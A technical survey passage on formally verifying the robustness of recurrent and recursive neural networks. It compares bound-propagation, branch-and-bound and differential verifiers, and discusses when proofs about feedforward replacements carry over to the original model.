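A recurrent network that reads a sequence usually has no fixed point to verify, because its input changes at every step. Most experiments therefore unroll the network to the length of the sequence and run bound propagation on the resulting graph. They compare two verifiers on the same trained network, inputs and perturbation size, so a difference in the number of proofs reflects the verifiers and their time limits. Comparisons between sequence lengths are less direct, because researchers usually train a separate network for each length.

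### Linear bounds through time

Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, extended linear relaxation to recurrent networks, including LSTMs. In a plain recurrent network, each neuron applies one activation function per step, so CROWN's pairs of lines are enough. An LSTM also multiplies uncertain quantities. Each of its units keeps a cell state c and a hidden state h, and at step k it computes

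c_k = σ(f_k)·c_{k−1} + σ(i_k)·tanh(g_k) and h_k = σ(o_k)·tanh(c_k),

where σ is the sigmoid and f, i, g and o are linear functions of the new input and the previous hidden states. The sigmoids act as gates, with values between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old cell state survives and how much new information enters.

Each of the three products depends on two variables, so POPQORN encloses it between two planes of the form αv + βz + γ, which it finds by gradient descent. The backward pass then works as it does with lines. For an LSTM with 32 units run over 14 steps, POPQORN must enclose 3 × 32 × 14 = 1,344 products.

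Ko and colleagues trained 12 networks on MNIST. They cut each image into 4, 7 or 14 frames, and the network read one frame per step. For each image, they used binary search to find the largest ε at which the lower bound on the true class's score was at least as high as the upper bound on every other class's score. They compared this certified radius with the size of the change an attack needed to alter the network's answer. The table gives averages for the networks with 32 hidden neurons, where each pixel may change by up to ε.

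| Network | Steps | Certified radius | Attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4 | 0.0190 | 0.2561 | 13.5 |
| Plain | 7 | 0.0131 | 0.2424 | 18.5 |
| Plain | 14 | 0.0083 | 0.2891 | 34.8 |
| LSTM | 4 | 0.0202 | 0.2546 | 12.6 |
| LSTM | 7 | 0.0165 | 0.2635 | 16.0 |
| LSTM | 14 | 0.0099 | 0.3148 | 31.8 |

The radii are comparable across lengths because cutting the image into more frames doesn't change which images a given radius allows. From 4 to 14 steps, the certified radius falls by half or more, while the smallest successful change found by the attack grows slightly. CLEVER-RNN, an uncertified estimate based on the network's gradients, also rises, from 0.083 to 0.093 for the plain network. These results suggest, but don't prove, that the certified radius falls because the bounds become looser with length, not because longer networks are more fragile. Smaller harmful changes may exist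 that neither the attack nor the estimate detects.

Certifying 1,000 images on a server with 16 GPUs took about four hours for LSTMs with 4 steps and a day for LSTMs with 14 steps.

### Choosing planes for the whole network

POPQORN picks one pair of planes for each product, regardless of the property it has to prove. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) showed that this loses precision and introduced PROVER, a verifier that chooses the planes to suit that property.

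The product of two numbers x and y, each between 0 and 1, shows why the choice matters. The constant 0, the plane x + y − 1, and their average, (x + y − 1)/2, all lie below xy, and the volume between each plane and the product is 1/4. Suppose the task is to find a lower bound on xy − 0.5x − 0.5y, whose true minimum is −0.5. The first two planes each give a bound of −1, while the average gives exactly −0.5. A method that chooses planes by volume cannot distinguish the average from the other two.

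To bound the product from below, PROVER first samples 100 points from the rectangle of possible values and solves a small linear program for the plane that fits most closely beneath the product at those points. This plane may rise above the product between the samples, so PROVER computes the largest violation exactly, by checking the corners and every point where a derivative is zero, and lowers the plane by that amount. It builds a plane above the product in the same way.

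The second stage repeats the sampling in four triangular parts of the rectangle, which gives five candidate planes on each side. For each product, PROVER then uses a weighted average of the candidates and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to raise the final lower bound on the margin. The weights are nonnegative and sum to one, so every average is sound and the search can stop at any time. This search is the LSTM counterpart of the slope search in α-CROWN.

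Ryou and colleagues compared POPQORN with two versions of PROVER, one using a single plane per side (LP) and the other using optimised averages (OPT), on a 32-unit LSTM that read MNIST images in 7 frames. For ten images, they searched for the largest ε that each method could certify when only one frame changed. Both versions of PROVER certified larger changes than POPQORN in every frame, and OPT certified the largest. For changes to the first frame, which pass through all seven steps, POPQORN took 2,160 seconds per image, LP 65 and OPT 348.

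In a second experiment, all frames could change by up to 0.01 per pixel. The percentages refer to the first 100 correctly classified images.

| Steps | Units per layer | LSTM layers | LP | OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 89% | 91% |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 73% | 92% |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 65% | 95% |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 56% | 63% |

Optimising the planes recovered what LP lost with more layers, but not what it lost with more time steps. OPT fell by 28 percentage points when the steps increased from 4 to 7, more than with any other change in the table. Ryou and colleagues suggest that extra layers give the optimiser more weights to adjust. That can't be the whole explanation, because extra time steps also add weights.

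PROVER was also the first verifier to certify LSTM speech classifiers. The perturbations apply to the raw audio, so the verifier must also bound the preprocessing, which includes squaring and logarithms. On a dataset of spoken digits averaging 14.7 frames per recording, using intervals instead of linear bounds for these two operations alone reduced LP's success rate from 70% to 20% for perturbations 80 decibels quieter than the signal. Intervals discard dependencies that linear bounds keep, and this loss weakens verification even before the first recurrent step.

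### Sensitive frames and loose bounds

Ko and colleagues also certified robustness to changes in one time step at a time, and used the results to find the steps a network is most sensitive to. On handwritten digits recorded as pen movements, early points tended to have smaller certified radii than later ones. They explained, plausibly, that each point is recorded relative to the previous one, so moving an early point shifts the rest of the digit.

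Ryou and colleagues found the same pattern in MNIST images cut into frames, where changing the first frame leaves the others unchanged. They attribute the pattern to the verifier, since relaxation errors from a change to frame 1 pass through every later step, while errors from a change to frame 7 affect only the last step.

A small certified radius for an input frame can mean that the network is sensitive to that frame or that the bounds are loose there. The radii alone don't show which, and loose bounds are a possible explanation for every unrolled network. A successful attack with a small perturbation restricted to the same frame would show that the sensitivity is real.

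### Branching on gates and products

Before 2024, branch and bound for neural networks mostly split ReLUs, which an ordinary LSTM doesn't contain. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin et al., 2024) extended it to other nonlinear functions. The paper's method, GenBaB, is part of alpha-beta-CROWN.

GenBaB splits the values that enter a nonlinear operation. Splitting a ReLU's input at zero makes the function linear on each side, but a sigmoid or a product stays curved wherever the split falls, so GenBaB looks for the point that leaves the smallest total area (or volume) between the upper and lower bounds. It computes these points in advance for many possible intervals and stores them in a table. This took 761 seconds for an LSTM and has to be done only once per model. One value that GenBaB can split in an LSTM is the cell state, which feeds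 both a tanh and the next step's product with the forget gate, so a single split tightens the bounds on both.

GenBaB chooses which value to split by estimating how much each possible split would improve the final bound. It saves a linear bound on each intermediate value in terms of the input and uses these bounds to skip the remaining steps of the backward pass, because a full pass for every candidate would take too long.

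Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on three LSTMs, including the 7-step MNIST network from the PROVER experiments. Before testing on CIFAR-10, they removed every image that plain CROWN could certify and every image on which a PGD attack succeeded, then kept 100 of the rest. The CIFAR-10 columns therefore measure success on hard cases, not verified accuracy.

| Method | MNIST, 7 steps, 32 units | CIFAR-10, 4 steps, 32 units | CIFAR-10, 4 steps, 64 units |
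|---|---|---|---|
| PROVER | 63 | 8 | 3 |
| Alpha-beta-CROWN without branching | 82 | 16 | 9 |
| GenBaB | 84 | 20 | 14 |
| Not broken by the attack | 98 | 100 | 100 |

The perturbation size was 0.01 on MNIST and 1/255 on CIFAR-10, and branching was limited to 300 seconds per image. On MNIST, alpha-beta-CROWN verified 21 more images than PROVER, 19 through its general-purpose bounds and two through branching. Branching helped much more on some loop-free models. For one small vision transformer, it raised the number of verified images from 1 to 49, out of the 67 that withstood the attack.

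One possible reason is that, to save time, GenBaB updates only the interval of the value it has split and leaves the other intermediate intervals unchanged. In a recurrent network, a narrower interval at an early step would also narrow the intervals at every later step, but GenBaB doesn't recompute them.

### Splitting early steps first

*Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, June 2026) presents a method based on that effect. The method starts from POPQORN's bounds and, if these are too loose, splits one neuron at a time and recomputes the bounds at all later steps.

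The backward pass shows how the steps are connected. Let a_t be the hidden state after step t, computed as

a_t = σ(y_t), with y_t = W a_{t−1} + U x_t + b,

where σ now stands for ReLU or tanh. After m steps, the score of a class is F = v·a_m + d. To find an upper bound on F, the verifier starts with the coefficients c_m = v. At each step, it multiplies every entry of c_t by the slope of that neuron's upper line if the entry is positive, and of its lower line if it is negative. Call the resulting row Λ_t, and let η_t be the matching sum of coefficients times intercepts. Substituting the formula for y_t gives the coefficients for the previous step,

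c_{t−1} = Λ_t W,

and when the pass reaches the start of the sequence, the bound is

F ≤ Λ₁W a₀ + Σ_t (Λ_t U x_t + Λ_t b + η_t) + d.

If each x_t can move by a Euclidean distance of at most ε, the perturbation adds ε‖Λ_t U‖ at every step. The relaxation error enters through η_t. The method bounds an unstable ReLU whose input lies between ℓ and u with two parallel lines of slope u/(u − ℓ), separated vertically by −ℓu/(u − ℓ). The coefficients in c_t have been multiplied by W once for each later step, so W can enlarge or shrink the direct effect of an early error. But an early error also widens the intervals at every later step, which can make more neurons unstable.

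A network with a single neuron shows the effect. Let a_t = ReLU(a_{t−1} + x_t) with a₀ = 0, where x₁ lies between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 0.2 and 2.2. The task is to prove that a₂ ≥ 0.1, which is true because a₁ is never negative and so a₂ ≥ 0.2. At step 1 the neuron is unstable and the verifier's lower line has slope 0.5, which gives a₁ ≥ 0.5x₁ ≥ −0.5. The verifier's lower bound on the input at step 2 is then −0.3, so it treats the neuron as unstable there too, and the proof fails.

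Splitting at step 1 solves the problem because a₁ then lies between 0 and 1 in both cases, so the input at step 2 is at least 0.2 and the neuron there is stable without a split. Splitting at step 2 doesn't help because the verifier can't tell that the negative-input case, where a₂ is 0, never occurs. This is why Lin and Hong process their chosen neurons in order of time.

GenBaB uses the multiplier term from β-CROWN to include each split condition in the backward pass. Lin and Hong's algorithm narrows the neuron's interval and recomputes the later bounds, but it has no such term, so each split may tighten the bounds less than it could.

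Splitting tanh at zero separates the part of the curve that bends upwards from the part that bends downwards. Straight lines fit each part more closely than they fit the whole curve, but some error remains.

### Choosing neurons by attribution

Splitting every unstable neuron would produce too many cases, so Lin and Hong rank the unstable neurons with SHAP, which divides a network's output into contributions from its parts. They compute each neuron's contribution to the score of the predicted class from gradients at randomly perturbed inputs, keep the five neurons with the largest contributions, and sort these by time step. This allows at most 31 splits, the number in a full binary tree with five levels. A poor ranking wastes splits but can't make a proof unsound.

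The ranking measures how much a neuron contributes to the score, but the proof depends on how much error the neuron's relaxation adds. A neuron with an input between −0.001 and 1 may contribute a lot to the score, but the gap between its bounding lines is only about 0.001, so splitting it barely improves the bound. GenBaB's estimate of the improved bound takes this into account. Lin and Hong didn't compare their ranking with GenBaB's or with a random choice, so their results don't show how much of the gain comes from the attribution scores.

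### Gains and running times for ReLU and tanh

Lin and Hong used CIFAR-10 images reshaped into sequences of 8 to 32 steps and MNIST digits represented as pen-stroke sequences of 30 to 45 steps. They took the first 50 samples of each dataset, including any the network misclassified, so a proof shows only that the prediction doesn't change. For each sample, they raised ε from 0.005 in increments of 0.001 until the bounds without splitting first failed, then tried the refinement at that ε.

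The next table adds up the results for networks with 16, 32 and 64 hidden neurons. Each cell gives the number of successful refinements out of the number attempted.

| Data and steps | ReLU | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 | 89 of 140 | 93 of 150 |
| CIFAR-10, 12 | 62 of 147 | 76 of 150 |
| CIFAR-10, 24 | 47 of 150 | 45 of 150 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 | 47 of 150 | 30 of 150 |
| Strokes, 30 | 54 of 150 | 58 of 150 |
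| Strokes, 35 | 38 of 150 | 36 of 150 |
| Strokes, 40 | 37 of 150 | 26 of 150 |
| Strokes, 45 | 19 of 150 | 31 of 150 |

A success means that splitting raised the certified radius past the point where the baseline failed, possibly by only 0.001. The counts therefore don't measure how many more inputs the method would certify at a fixed ε.

Success is rarer for longer sequences because the number of splits stays the same while the number of neurons grows. A network with 16 neurons and 8 steps has 128 places to split, so five candidates cover about 4% of them. A network with 64 neurons and 45 steps has 2,880 places, and five candidates cover less than 0.2%. On the stroke data, networks with 128 neurons did worse still, with 17 successes in 200 attempts for ReLU and 4 in 200 for tanh.

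Tanh networks with 16 neurons often gained more than the corresponding ReLU networks, while ReLU tended to do better at larger widths. According to Lin and Hong, tightening the bounds on a few curves is enough to change the result in a small network, but in a larger one it helps more to remove a neuron's error completely, which is possible only for ReLU.

The refinement always took longer than the baseline alone, and its running time increased with sequence length. It was consistently slower for tanh because the method has to recompute the enclosing lines in every branch. Computing the attribution scores took about the same time for both activations. Lin and Hong found that most of the computation went into bounding the branches rather than ranking the neurons.

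They also tested small LSTMs on MNIST, choosing split points by the same area criterion as Shi and colleagues. Across all four widths, the refinement succeeded in 112 of 176 attempts with 2 steps, 89 of 200 with 4 steps and 42 of 200 with 7.

All these gains are measured against a baseline with 2019-style bounds, which doesn't optimise the slopes of its lower lines. In the one-neuron example, a lower line with slope 0 gives a₁ ≥ 0 and proves the claim without any split, and α-CROWN's search could find that line. Lin and Hong cite PROVER and GenBaB but didn't run them on the same networks, so it is unknown how many of the recovered proofs a current verifier would find anyway.

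### Agents with memory

In the experiments so far, the input sequence is fixed apart from small changes. A recurrent agent, however, influences its own future inputs, because its actions change the environment it observes. Hosseini and colleagues developed Bound Propagation through Time for this case. It puts a box around the joint state of the environment and the agent's memory, bounds one step of the whole system, puts a new box around the result, and repeats this up to the required time. If the last box doesn't satisfy the property, the result is "unknown", and the exact mixed-integer method is used instead.

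In the lunar-lander experiment, bound propagation alone settled some queries, all within the first three steps, in at most 0.2 seconds each. The cart-pole and pendulum experiments always required the exact method. So did the experiment in which a group of agents had to spread out over several landmarks, and its running time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

Bound propagation was more useful for simplifying the exact method's program. At steps 8 to 10 of the lunar-lander task, this made the verifier 1.4 to 4.1 times as fast as the exact method alone. Hosseini and colleagues describe the speed-up at later steps as around tenfold, but their timings show an improvement that large only over the older method that unrolls the network, or where the bounds answer the query without the exact solver.

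Ko, Ryou, Lin and their colleagues trained a new network for each sequence length, so differences in training and frame size could account for part of the decline. The lunar-lander experiment avoids this problem by running a single trained controller for more and more steps, as a weight-tied model does. Its bounds become too loose after the third step. However, the verifier put a box around the state after every step. Bounding the whole unrolled graph might have worked for more steps, as it did in Chen and colleagues' cart experiments.

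### One bound for all inputs

The methods above compute new bounds for every input sequence. The 2025 Lipschitz certificate for recurrent networks instead uses a convex relaxation to find a Lipschitz constant for a given number of steps. If L is such a constant for the margin between two classes, and the margin on the original input is M, then no input change smaller than M/L can reverse the order of the two classes. CLEVER-RNN also divides a margin by a Lipschitz constant, but it only estimates the constant, so its result isn't a proof.

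Once L is available, each further input needs only a division. But as with equilibrium models, L has to allow for the most sensitive inputs. For example, a single neuron might follow a_t = tanh(2a_{t−1} + x_t). If its state stays near 0, each step doubles a small deviation, so nine steps multiply it by 512. L has to cover this case because it applies to all inputs. With no further input, however, the state can settle near 0.96, where tanh is almost flat and each step multiplies a small deviation by about 0.17. A verifier that computes bounds around one particular sequence can use this smaller factor if its intervals stay narrow enough.

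### Recurrent networks in the verification competition

VNN-COMP 2026 had no recurrent benchmarks, so it didn't test its entrants' claims to support recurrent networks. For alpha-beta-CROWN, the published evidence comes from Shi and colleagues' tests on three LSTMs with 4 or 7 steps and at most 64 units. "Support" here means that the tool can process the operations in the graph and return sound bounds, but those bounds may be too loose to prove anything after 40 steps.

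The competition has tested some of the same operations in loop-free graphs. A benchmark from 2023, whose graph contains sigmoids and products, checks whether a network's plan for running power plants satisfies physical constraints. GenBaB proved 22 of the 23 instances, and an attack found a counterexample to the other. Without branching, the verifier proved only 16. These results are reasonable evidence that the code handles the individual operations correctly, but they don't show how errors accumulate when a network repeats those operations.

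Without a shared benchmark, false proofs are also harder to catch. When Shi and colleagues compared published results for a feedforward sigmoid network, they noticed that another team had reported proofs for 96 of 100 images, although an attack left at most 92 that could be robust, so at least four of the proofs were wrong. They could see this because several groups had used the same network, images and ε. PROVER's 7-step LSTM has begun to serve as a shared benchmark, since Shi and colleagues reused it, but Lin and Hong trained their own networks.

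## Replacing a recursive block with a feedforward network: what the proof then covers

A verifier that can't process loops can still process a feedforward network that replaces the recursive model. A sound proof then holds for the feedforward network, but whether it also holds for the recursive model depends on what the replacement preserved.

### What each replacement preserves

Full unrolling computes the same function as K passes of the original.

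*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* replaces the recurrent network with a feedforward snapshot network that uses an invariant in place of the memory. The snapshot network over-approximates the recurrent network, so a property proved for it also holds for the original, but a counterexample may not be valid there. The basic construction requires the property to impose the same conditions at every time step.

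Truncation also unrolls the block, but the stand-in has fewer copies than the deployed model has passes.

Other replacements compute a different function from the original network. A developer may untie the layers, giving each copy of the block its own weights, and then train the network further. Untying doesn't change the function, because all the copies start with the same weights, but the further training does. A developer may also train a network that answers in a single pass, or distil the model by training a new network to imitate its outputs.

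| Replacement | Network the proof is about | What is proved | What the original still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full unrolling | The original, run for K passes | The property after K passes | Nothing, if it always runs K passes |
| Memory replaced by an invariant | A network that allows all the original's states and more | The property at every step the invariant covers | A proof that the invariant holds |
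| Truncation to k passes | The original, stopped after k passes | The property after k passes | A limit on how far the state moves after pass k |
| Untied, single-pass, retrained or distilled network | The new network only | The property of the new network | A limit on the difference in scores over the whole input set |

In every case the verifier receives an ordinary acyclic graph and returns the same kind of result. Readers of a published certificate, such as one from the Veriphi study of tiny recursive models, therefore need to find out how the researchers built the graph.

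### When a certified margin carries over

Let F_y(x) be the original's score for class y and G_y(x) the stand-in's score. Suppose that

|F_y(x) − G_y(x)| ≤ δ for every class y and every x in the input set,

and that the verifier has proved that the true class t leads every other class in the stand-in by at least m. In the worst case, the original scores t lower by δ and the rival higher by δ, so

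F_t(x) − F_y(x) ≥ (G_t(x) − δ) − (G_y(x) + δ) ≥ m − 2δ.

If the feedforward network's certified margin is above 2δ, the original recursive network is also robust. For example, if the margin is 0.6 and δ is 0.2, the true class still leads by at least 0.2 in the original. If δ is 0.35, the lower bound is −0.1, so the original may or may not be robust.

*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses this rule for pruned networks, which have had some of their weights removed. It counts the images whose certified margin in the pruned network is more than twice the error bound. These images' share of the dataset is a lower bound on the original network's certified accuracy.

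Applying the rule requires the verifier's lower bound on the margin, because a result of "verified" means only that m is positive. Many published results give only the share of inputs verified.

The factor of two is unnecessary if a verifier can bound the change in the margin F_t − F_y directly, because the certified margin then only has to exceed that bound. For example, a stand-in that raises every score by 5 has δ = 5 but the same margins as the original.

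### Agreement on test data

Even if the stand-in and the original choose the same class for all 10,000 test images, their scores can be very different, so this agreement doesn't provide a δ. Comparing the scores is more informative, but the largest difference on the test images is only a lower bound on δ, because the robustness query also covers all the images within ε of each test image, and the difference may be larger at one of those.

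Random sampling can support a statistical claim. If no difference exceeds some value on 10,000 independent random inputs, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of inputs from the same distribution exceed it. But random sampling rarely finds adversarial perturbations, and a single one makes a robustness claim false.

A feedforward replacement can fit the training data well and still fail on other inputs. In *Equilibrium Reasoners*, Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) trained a feedforward network that solved 93.8% of its training Sudokus but only 2.6% of the test Sudokus.

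### Stopping the loop early

For truncation, the recursive block itself can provide the missing bound. Suppose the stand-in has k copies, the deployed model runs K passes, and the last step in the stand-in moves the state by s = ‖z_k − z_{k−1}‖. If the block is a contraction with factor L for each fixed input, the next step is at most Ls, the one after that at most L²s, and so on. Adding up the remaining steps gives

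‖z_K − z_k‖ ≤ (L + L² + … + L^{K−k})s = L(1 − L^{K−k})s/(1 − L) ≤ Ls/(1 − L).

The last expression also bounds the distance from z_k to the fixed point. With s = 0.01, this bound is 0.01 for L = 0.5, 0.09 for L = 0.9 and 0.99 for L = 0.99. If the feedforward network is only five passes short, the sum for L = 0.99 is 0.049, so a contraction factor close to one loosens the bound less when few passes are missing.

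Suppose a movement of length d can change the difference between two scores by at most 2d, and the certified margin is 0.6. With L = 0.9, the movement is at most 0.09, so the margin remains at least 0.6 − 2 × 0.09 = 0.42 and the answer stays the same. With L = 0.99 and no limit on the number of passes, the bound does not guarantee that the answer stays the same.

The step size s must be a bound over the whole input set, not a value measured on one run. A verifier can compute this bound by adding z_k − z_{k−1} as an extra output of the unrolled graph, but the bound can widen with k, like any other. In the two-dimensional block used earlier, L is 0.99, and even with exact step sizes it takes more than 460 passes for the formula to limit the remaining movement to 0.1.

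A block may be a contraction only in one region of its state space. The argument still works if that region contains z_{k−1} and every state within Ls/(1 − L) of z_k, because later states then can't leave it. Huang and colleagues derive a similar local condition for recursive models. If a fixed point decodes to the right answer with margin γ, and each score difference changes by at most G per unit of distance, then a state in the same region decodes correctly whenever

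residual < (1 − L)γ/G,

where the residual is the distance the next pass would move the state. They add that a small residual near a wrong fixed point shows only that the model has converged, not that its answer is correct.

Tiny recursive models are not guaranteed to be contractive, and their answers can change late in a run. Huang and colleagues plotted a 32-step run on one Sudoku in which a cell switched back and forth between 2 and 6, with a 3 at step 8, before the model reached a consistent solution. A proof about an early answer might cover a digit that the model later replaces.

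On a sample of 2,048 Sudokus, their own model solved 84.3% after 16 steps and 96.1% after 1,024, so truncating it to 16 steps changes the answer on at least 11.8% of the puzzles. On those puzzles, a margin certified for the 16-step version cannot hold for the 1,024-step version, however precise the verifier is.

### Bounding the difference directly

When the feedforward network computes a different function from the block it replaces, the simplest way to certify δ is to put both networks in one graph, give them the same input and bound the difference between their outputs. This is sound, but the bounds are often too loose because the verifier relaxes the two networks' neurons independently.

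Two copies of the neuron ReLU(x), with the same input x between −1 and 1, always have a difference of zero. To bound this difference from above, linear relaxation uses the upper line (x + 1)/2 for one copy and the lower line αx for the other. The best choice, α = 0.5, gives a bound of 0.5, while plain intervals give a bound of 1.

Differential verification avoids this loss by pairing the neurons of the two networks and tracking the difference within each pair. In this example, the two inputs differ by zero, so the outputs do too. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) gives a similar example with two copies of a small network. Tracking the difference proves that it is zero, while analysing the copies separately only bounds it between −1 and 1.

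The method was first developed for feedforward ReLU networks. Mohammadinejad, Paulsen and colleagues (2020) extended it in *DIFFRNN* to recurrent networks with the same structure but different weights. They first tested POPQORN, the linear-relaxation verifier for recurrent networks, on the difference between two identical networks. POPQORN could not prove that the outputs differed by less than 2.0, while their own tool, DiffRNN, could prove any positive bound.

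For a plain recurrent network, let h_t be the original's state after step t, h′_t the modified network's state and Δ_t = h′_t − h_t. The inputs to the paired activation functions differ by

d_t = W′Δ_{t−1} + (W′ − W)h_{t−1} + (U′ − U)x_t,

where W and U are the original weights for the state and the new input, and W′ and U′ are the modified ones. The first term carries the old difference forward. The other two add the new difference that the changed weights create at this step. If the weights are identical, all three terms stay at zero.

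DiffRNN then has to bound σ(a + d) − σ(a), where a is the input to the original neuron. This difference increases with d, so its extremes occur at the ends of d's interval. For a fixed positive d, the difference for sigmoid and tanh is largest at a = −d/2, where the two inputs are symmetric around the steepest point, and it shrinks on both sides. The extremes are therefore at −d/2 or at the ends of a's interval, so DiffRNN can compute them by checking a few cases.

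For example, if a lies between −3 and 3 and d is 0.2, the sigmoid's outputs differ by at most 0.05. Bounding the two outputs separately and subtracting would allow a difference of 0.91.

### Rounding the weights of a recursive block

For the two-dimensional block, tracking the difference between the original and rounded versions over several passes gives a much tighter bound than subtracting their output ranges. Rounding the block's weights from 0.7 to the nearest 16-bit number gives 0.700195. Suppose both versions start from the same point in the box of half-width 0.1. After eight passes, each coordinate covers a range of half-width 0.092 in either version. Subtracting these ranges, even when they are exact, bounds the difference only by about 0.185. Tracking the difference with intervals bounds it by 0.002.

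However, the difference intervals have the same wrapping effect as ordinary ones, so their width grows by about 40% at every pass. From 22 passes on, they are wider than the interval obtained by subtracting the exact ranges. Difference tracking starts with much smaller errors, but they can still grow exponentially in a loop.

### What DiffRNN proved

Mohammadinejad and colleagues tested this kind of change. They rounded the weights of trained networks from 32 to 16 bits, then tried to prove that no output changed by more than a stated δ. In half the queries, every input could vary by 1% of its range, and in the other half, three randomly chosen inputs could take any value. The data were handwritten digits (MNIST) and smartphone sensor readings labelled with activities such as walking or sitting. Each row covers 600 queries.

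| Data and network | δ | DiffRNN | POPQORN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activities, plain recurrent | 2 | 598 | 478 |
| MNIST, plain recurrent | 1 | 502 | 141 |
| Activities, LSTM | 0.1 | 600 | 0 |

The figure of 141 is the sum of POPQORN's results for the individual networks, although the paper's text gives 156. On the plain activity networks, POPQORN completed 282 of 300 proofs when only three inputs varied. When all the inputs varied, it completed 196, while DiffRNN completed all 300.

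These limits are loose for such a small change in the weights. The activity networks typically produce scores between −20 and 20. With δ = 2, a margin carries over only if it is above 4, a tenth of that range. The LSTM result is more useful because with δ = 0.1, a margin above 0.2 is enough.

The success did not extend to LSTMs trained on MNIST, for which neither DiffRNN nor POPQORN proved anything. An LSTM multiplies its gates by other uncertain values, so DiffRNN has to bound differences between products, with four uncertain quantities in each difference. It searches for the extremes numerically, then uses dReal, a solver for nonlinear arithmetic, to check that the bounds are sound. If dReal finds a violation, DiffRNN widens the bounds and checks again. On the MNIST networks, the difference intervals became loose after two time steps, and dReal works poorly on wide intervals. POPQORN was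 faster but could not prove even a difference bound of 20, the full width of the typical score range.

Plain networks also became harder to verify with more steps. When all pixels varied, DiffRNN proved 100 of 100 MNIST queries for the network with 4 steps, 57 for 7 steps and 50 for 14 steps, even though the longer networks had fewer neurons. Mohammadinejad and colleagues state that the tool gives tight bounds only for networks with one layer and up to 20 steps. A single supervision step of a tiny recursive model evaluates 42 layers.

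### Pairing a recursive model with a feedforward one

Rounded weights are an easy case for differential verification because each neuron in the original network clearly corresponds to one in the rounded network, with almost the same weights. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) states that differential verification gives tighter bounds when the two networks have the same architecture and similar weights.

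A feedforward stand-in with untied layers can meet the first condition if it has as many layers as the unrolled model, with the same widths, so that each layer has a counterpart. But further training changes the weights, which adds the term (W′ − W)h_{t−1} to the difference between the two networks at every pass, and later passes may amplify it.

Two independently trained networks can compute the same function with their hidden neurons in a different order. If a verifier pairs these neurons by position, it finds large differences in every hidden layer, although the outputs agree exactly. It would first have to find the right pairing, and there may not be one, because two networks can compute the same outputs through quite different intermediate values.

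A single-pass replacement has too few layers to match each pass of the recursive block, so the verifier has to compare the two networks' outputs in a joint graph, which adds the relaxation errors of both. That graph contains the unrolled recursive model, which the replacement was meant to avoid. If the verifier can bound this model tightly enough to certify a small bound δ on the output difference, it can probably prove the original property directly.

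Certifying δ can still save work if one bound covers many queries. Once δ is proved for all permitted images, each later robustness query needs only the stand-in. This is most plausible for small changes, such as rounding or replacing an activation function.

*Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* covers a replacement of that kind, with polynomials in place of the activation functions. It extends the differential verifier VeryDiff by splitting the difference at each neuron into two parts. The first comes from applying the same activation to two slightly different inputs, and the verifier bounds it using limits on the activation's slope. The second comes from applying the activation and the polynomial to the same input, and the verifier bounds it using the polynomial's largest approximation error.

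Branching may also tighten such bounds. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) applies it to relational queries, which concern several network executions at once. But these methods all still need a useful correspondence between the networks, and DiffRNN's results are for pairs of recurrent networks, not for a recurrent network paired with a feedforward one.

### A guarantee carried over by an error bound

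In control engineering, a feedforward network can replace an iterative computation and keep its guarantee. Model predictive control chooses each action by solving an optimisation problem about the system's predicted future, usually with an iterative solver. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) replaces the solver with a network. The original controller's guarantee carries over to the network, which depends on a safety margin larger than the approximation error. Verifying a recursive model through a feedforward replacement depends on the same kind of margin, but the guarantee has to carry over from the replacement to the original.

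The first step is to choose E, the largest error the network may make in any action. The original controller is then designed to keep the system within its limits even if every action is off by up to E. The same guarantee holds for any network whose actions are always within E of this controller's.

To show that the network does stay within E, they compare each state x with a nearby training state x*. Let κ be the controller and N the network, with Lipschitz constants L_κ and L_N, and let e be the network's largest error on the training data. Then

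‖κ(x) − N(x)‖ ≤ ‖κ(x) − κ(x\*)‖ + ‖κ(x\*) − N(x\*)‖ + ‖N(x\*) − N(x)‖ ≤ (L_κ + L_N)‖x − x\*‖ + e.

The error is therefore at most E if every state has a suitable training state within a distance of (E − e)/(L_κ + L_N).

In the main example, the state consists of four chemical concentrations in a reactor. With E = 0.05, e = 0.01, L_κ = 3.15 and L_N = 3.5, the required distance is 0.006. Covering the permitted states this densely took 6,417,883 training points. In 100 simulated runs, the largest of 16,000 measured errors was 0.00086, and the system never left its limits. The average time to compute an action fell from 20.73 to 0.59 milliseconds.

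The simulations are consistent with the guarantee, but the guarantee comes from a theorem with two conditions that the example does not fully establish. Alsmeier and colleagues enforced the network's Lipschitz constant during training, but estimated the controller's constant numerically at 10,000 points, so the true value could be higher. The controller can also change abruptly between regions of the state space, and the theorem requires x and x* to lie in the same region. Dense coverage alone doesn't ensure this, as Alsmeier and colleagues point out.

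The same argument could in principle provide a δ for a recursive model and its distilled version. It only compares outputs, so it avoids the problem of pairing neurons. However, it would need a Lipschitz constant for all K passes together, and the number of training points grows exponentially with the input dimension. Four dimensions took more than six million points. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, even two values per pixel would require about 10²³⁶ images.

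A developer could also replace only the block and keep the loop. If the new block is always within η of the old one, and the old block stretches distances by at most a factor L, the states after K passes differ by at most

η(1 + L + L² + … + L^{K−1}).

Alsmeier and colleagues use the same sum to allow for the network's errors in the predicted states. In their second example, which models a drone's vertical motion, L is 1.05. By step 29 the sum is so large that, to stay safe, the controller cannot use 31% of the permitted altitude range and 37% of the velocity range. For a contraction (L < 1), the sum stays below η/(1 − L), so a small error in the block causes only a bounded error in the state.

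### What feedforward replacements lose

Huang and colleagues measured how a network's ability to solve puzzles changes without weight tying. They used Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard Sudokus, and counted a puzzle as solved only if every cell was correct. The table shows some of the steps from a feedforward network to a recursive one. Each use of a block counts as one layer evaluation, even if the network has used that block before.

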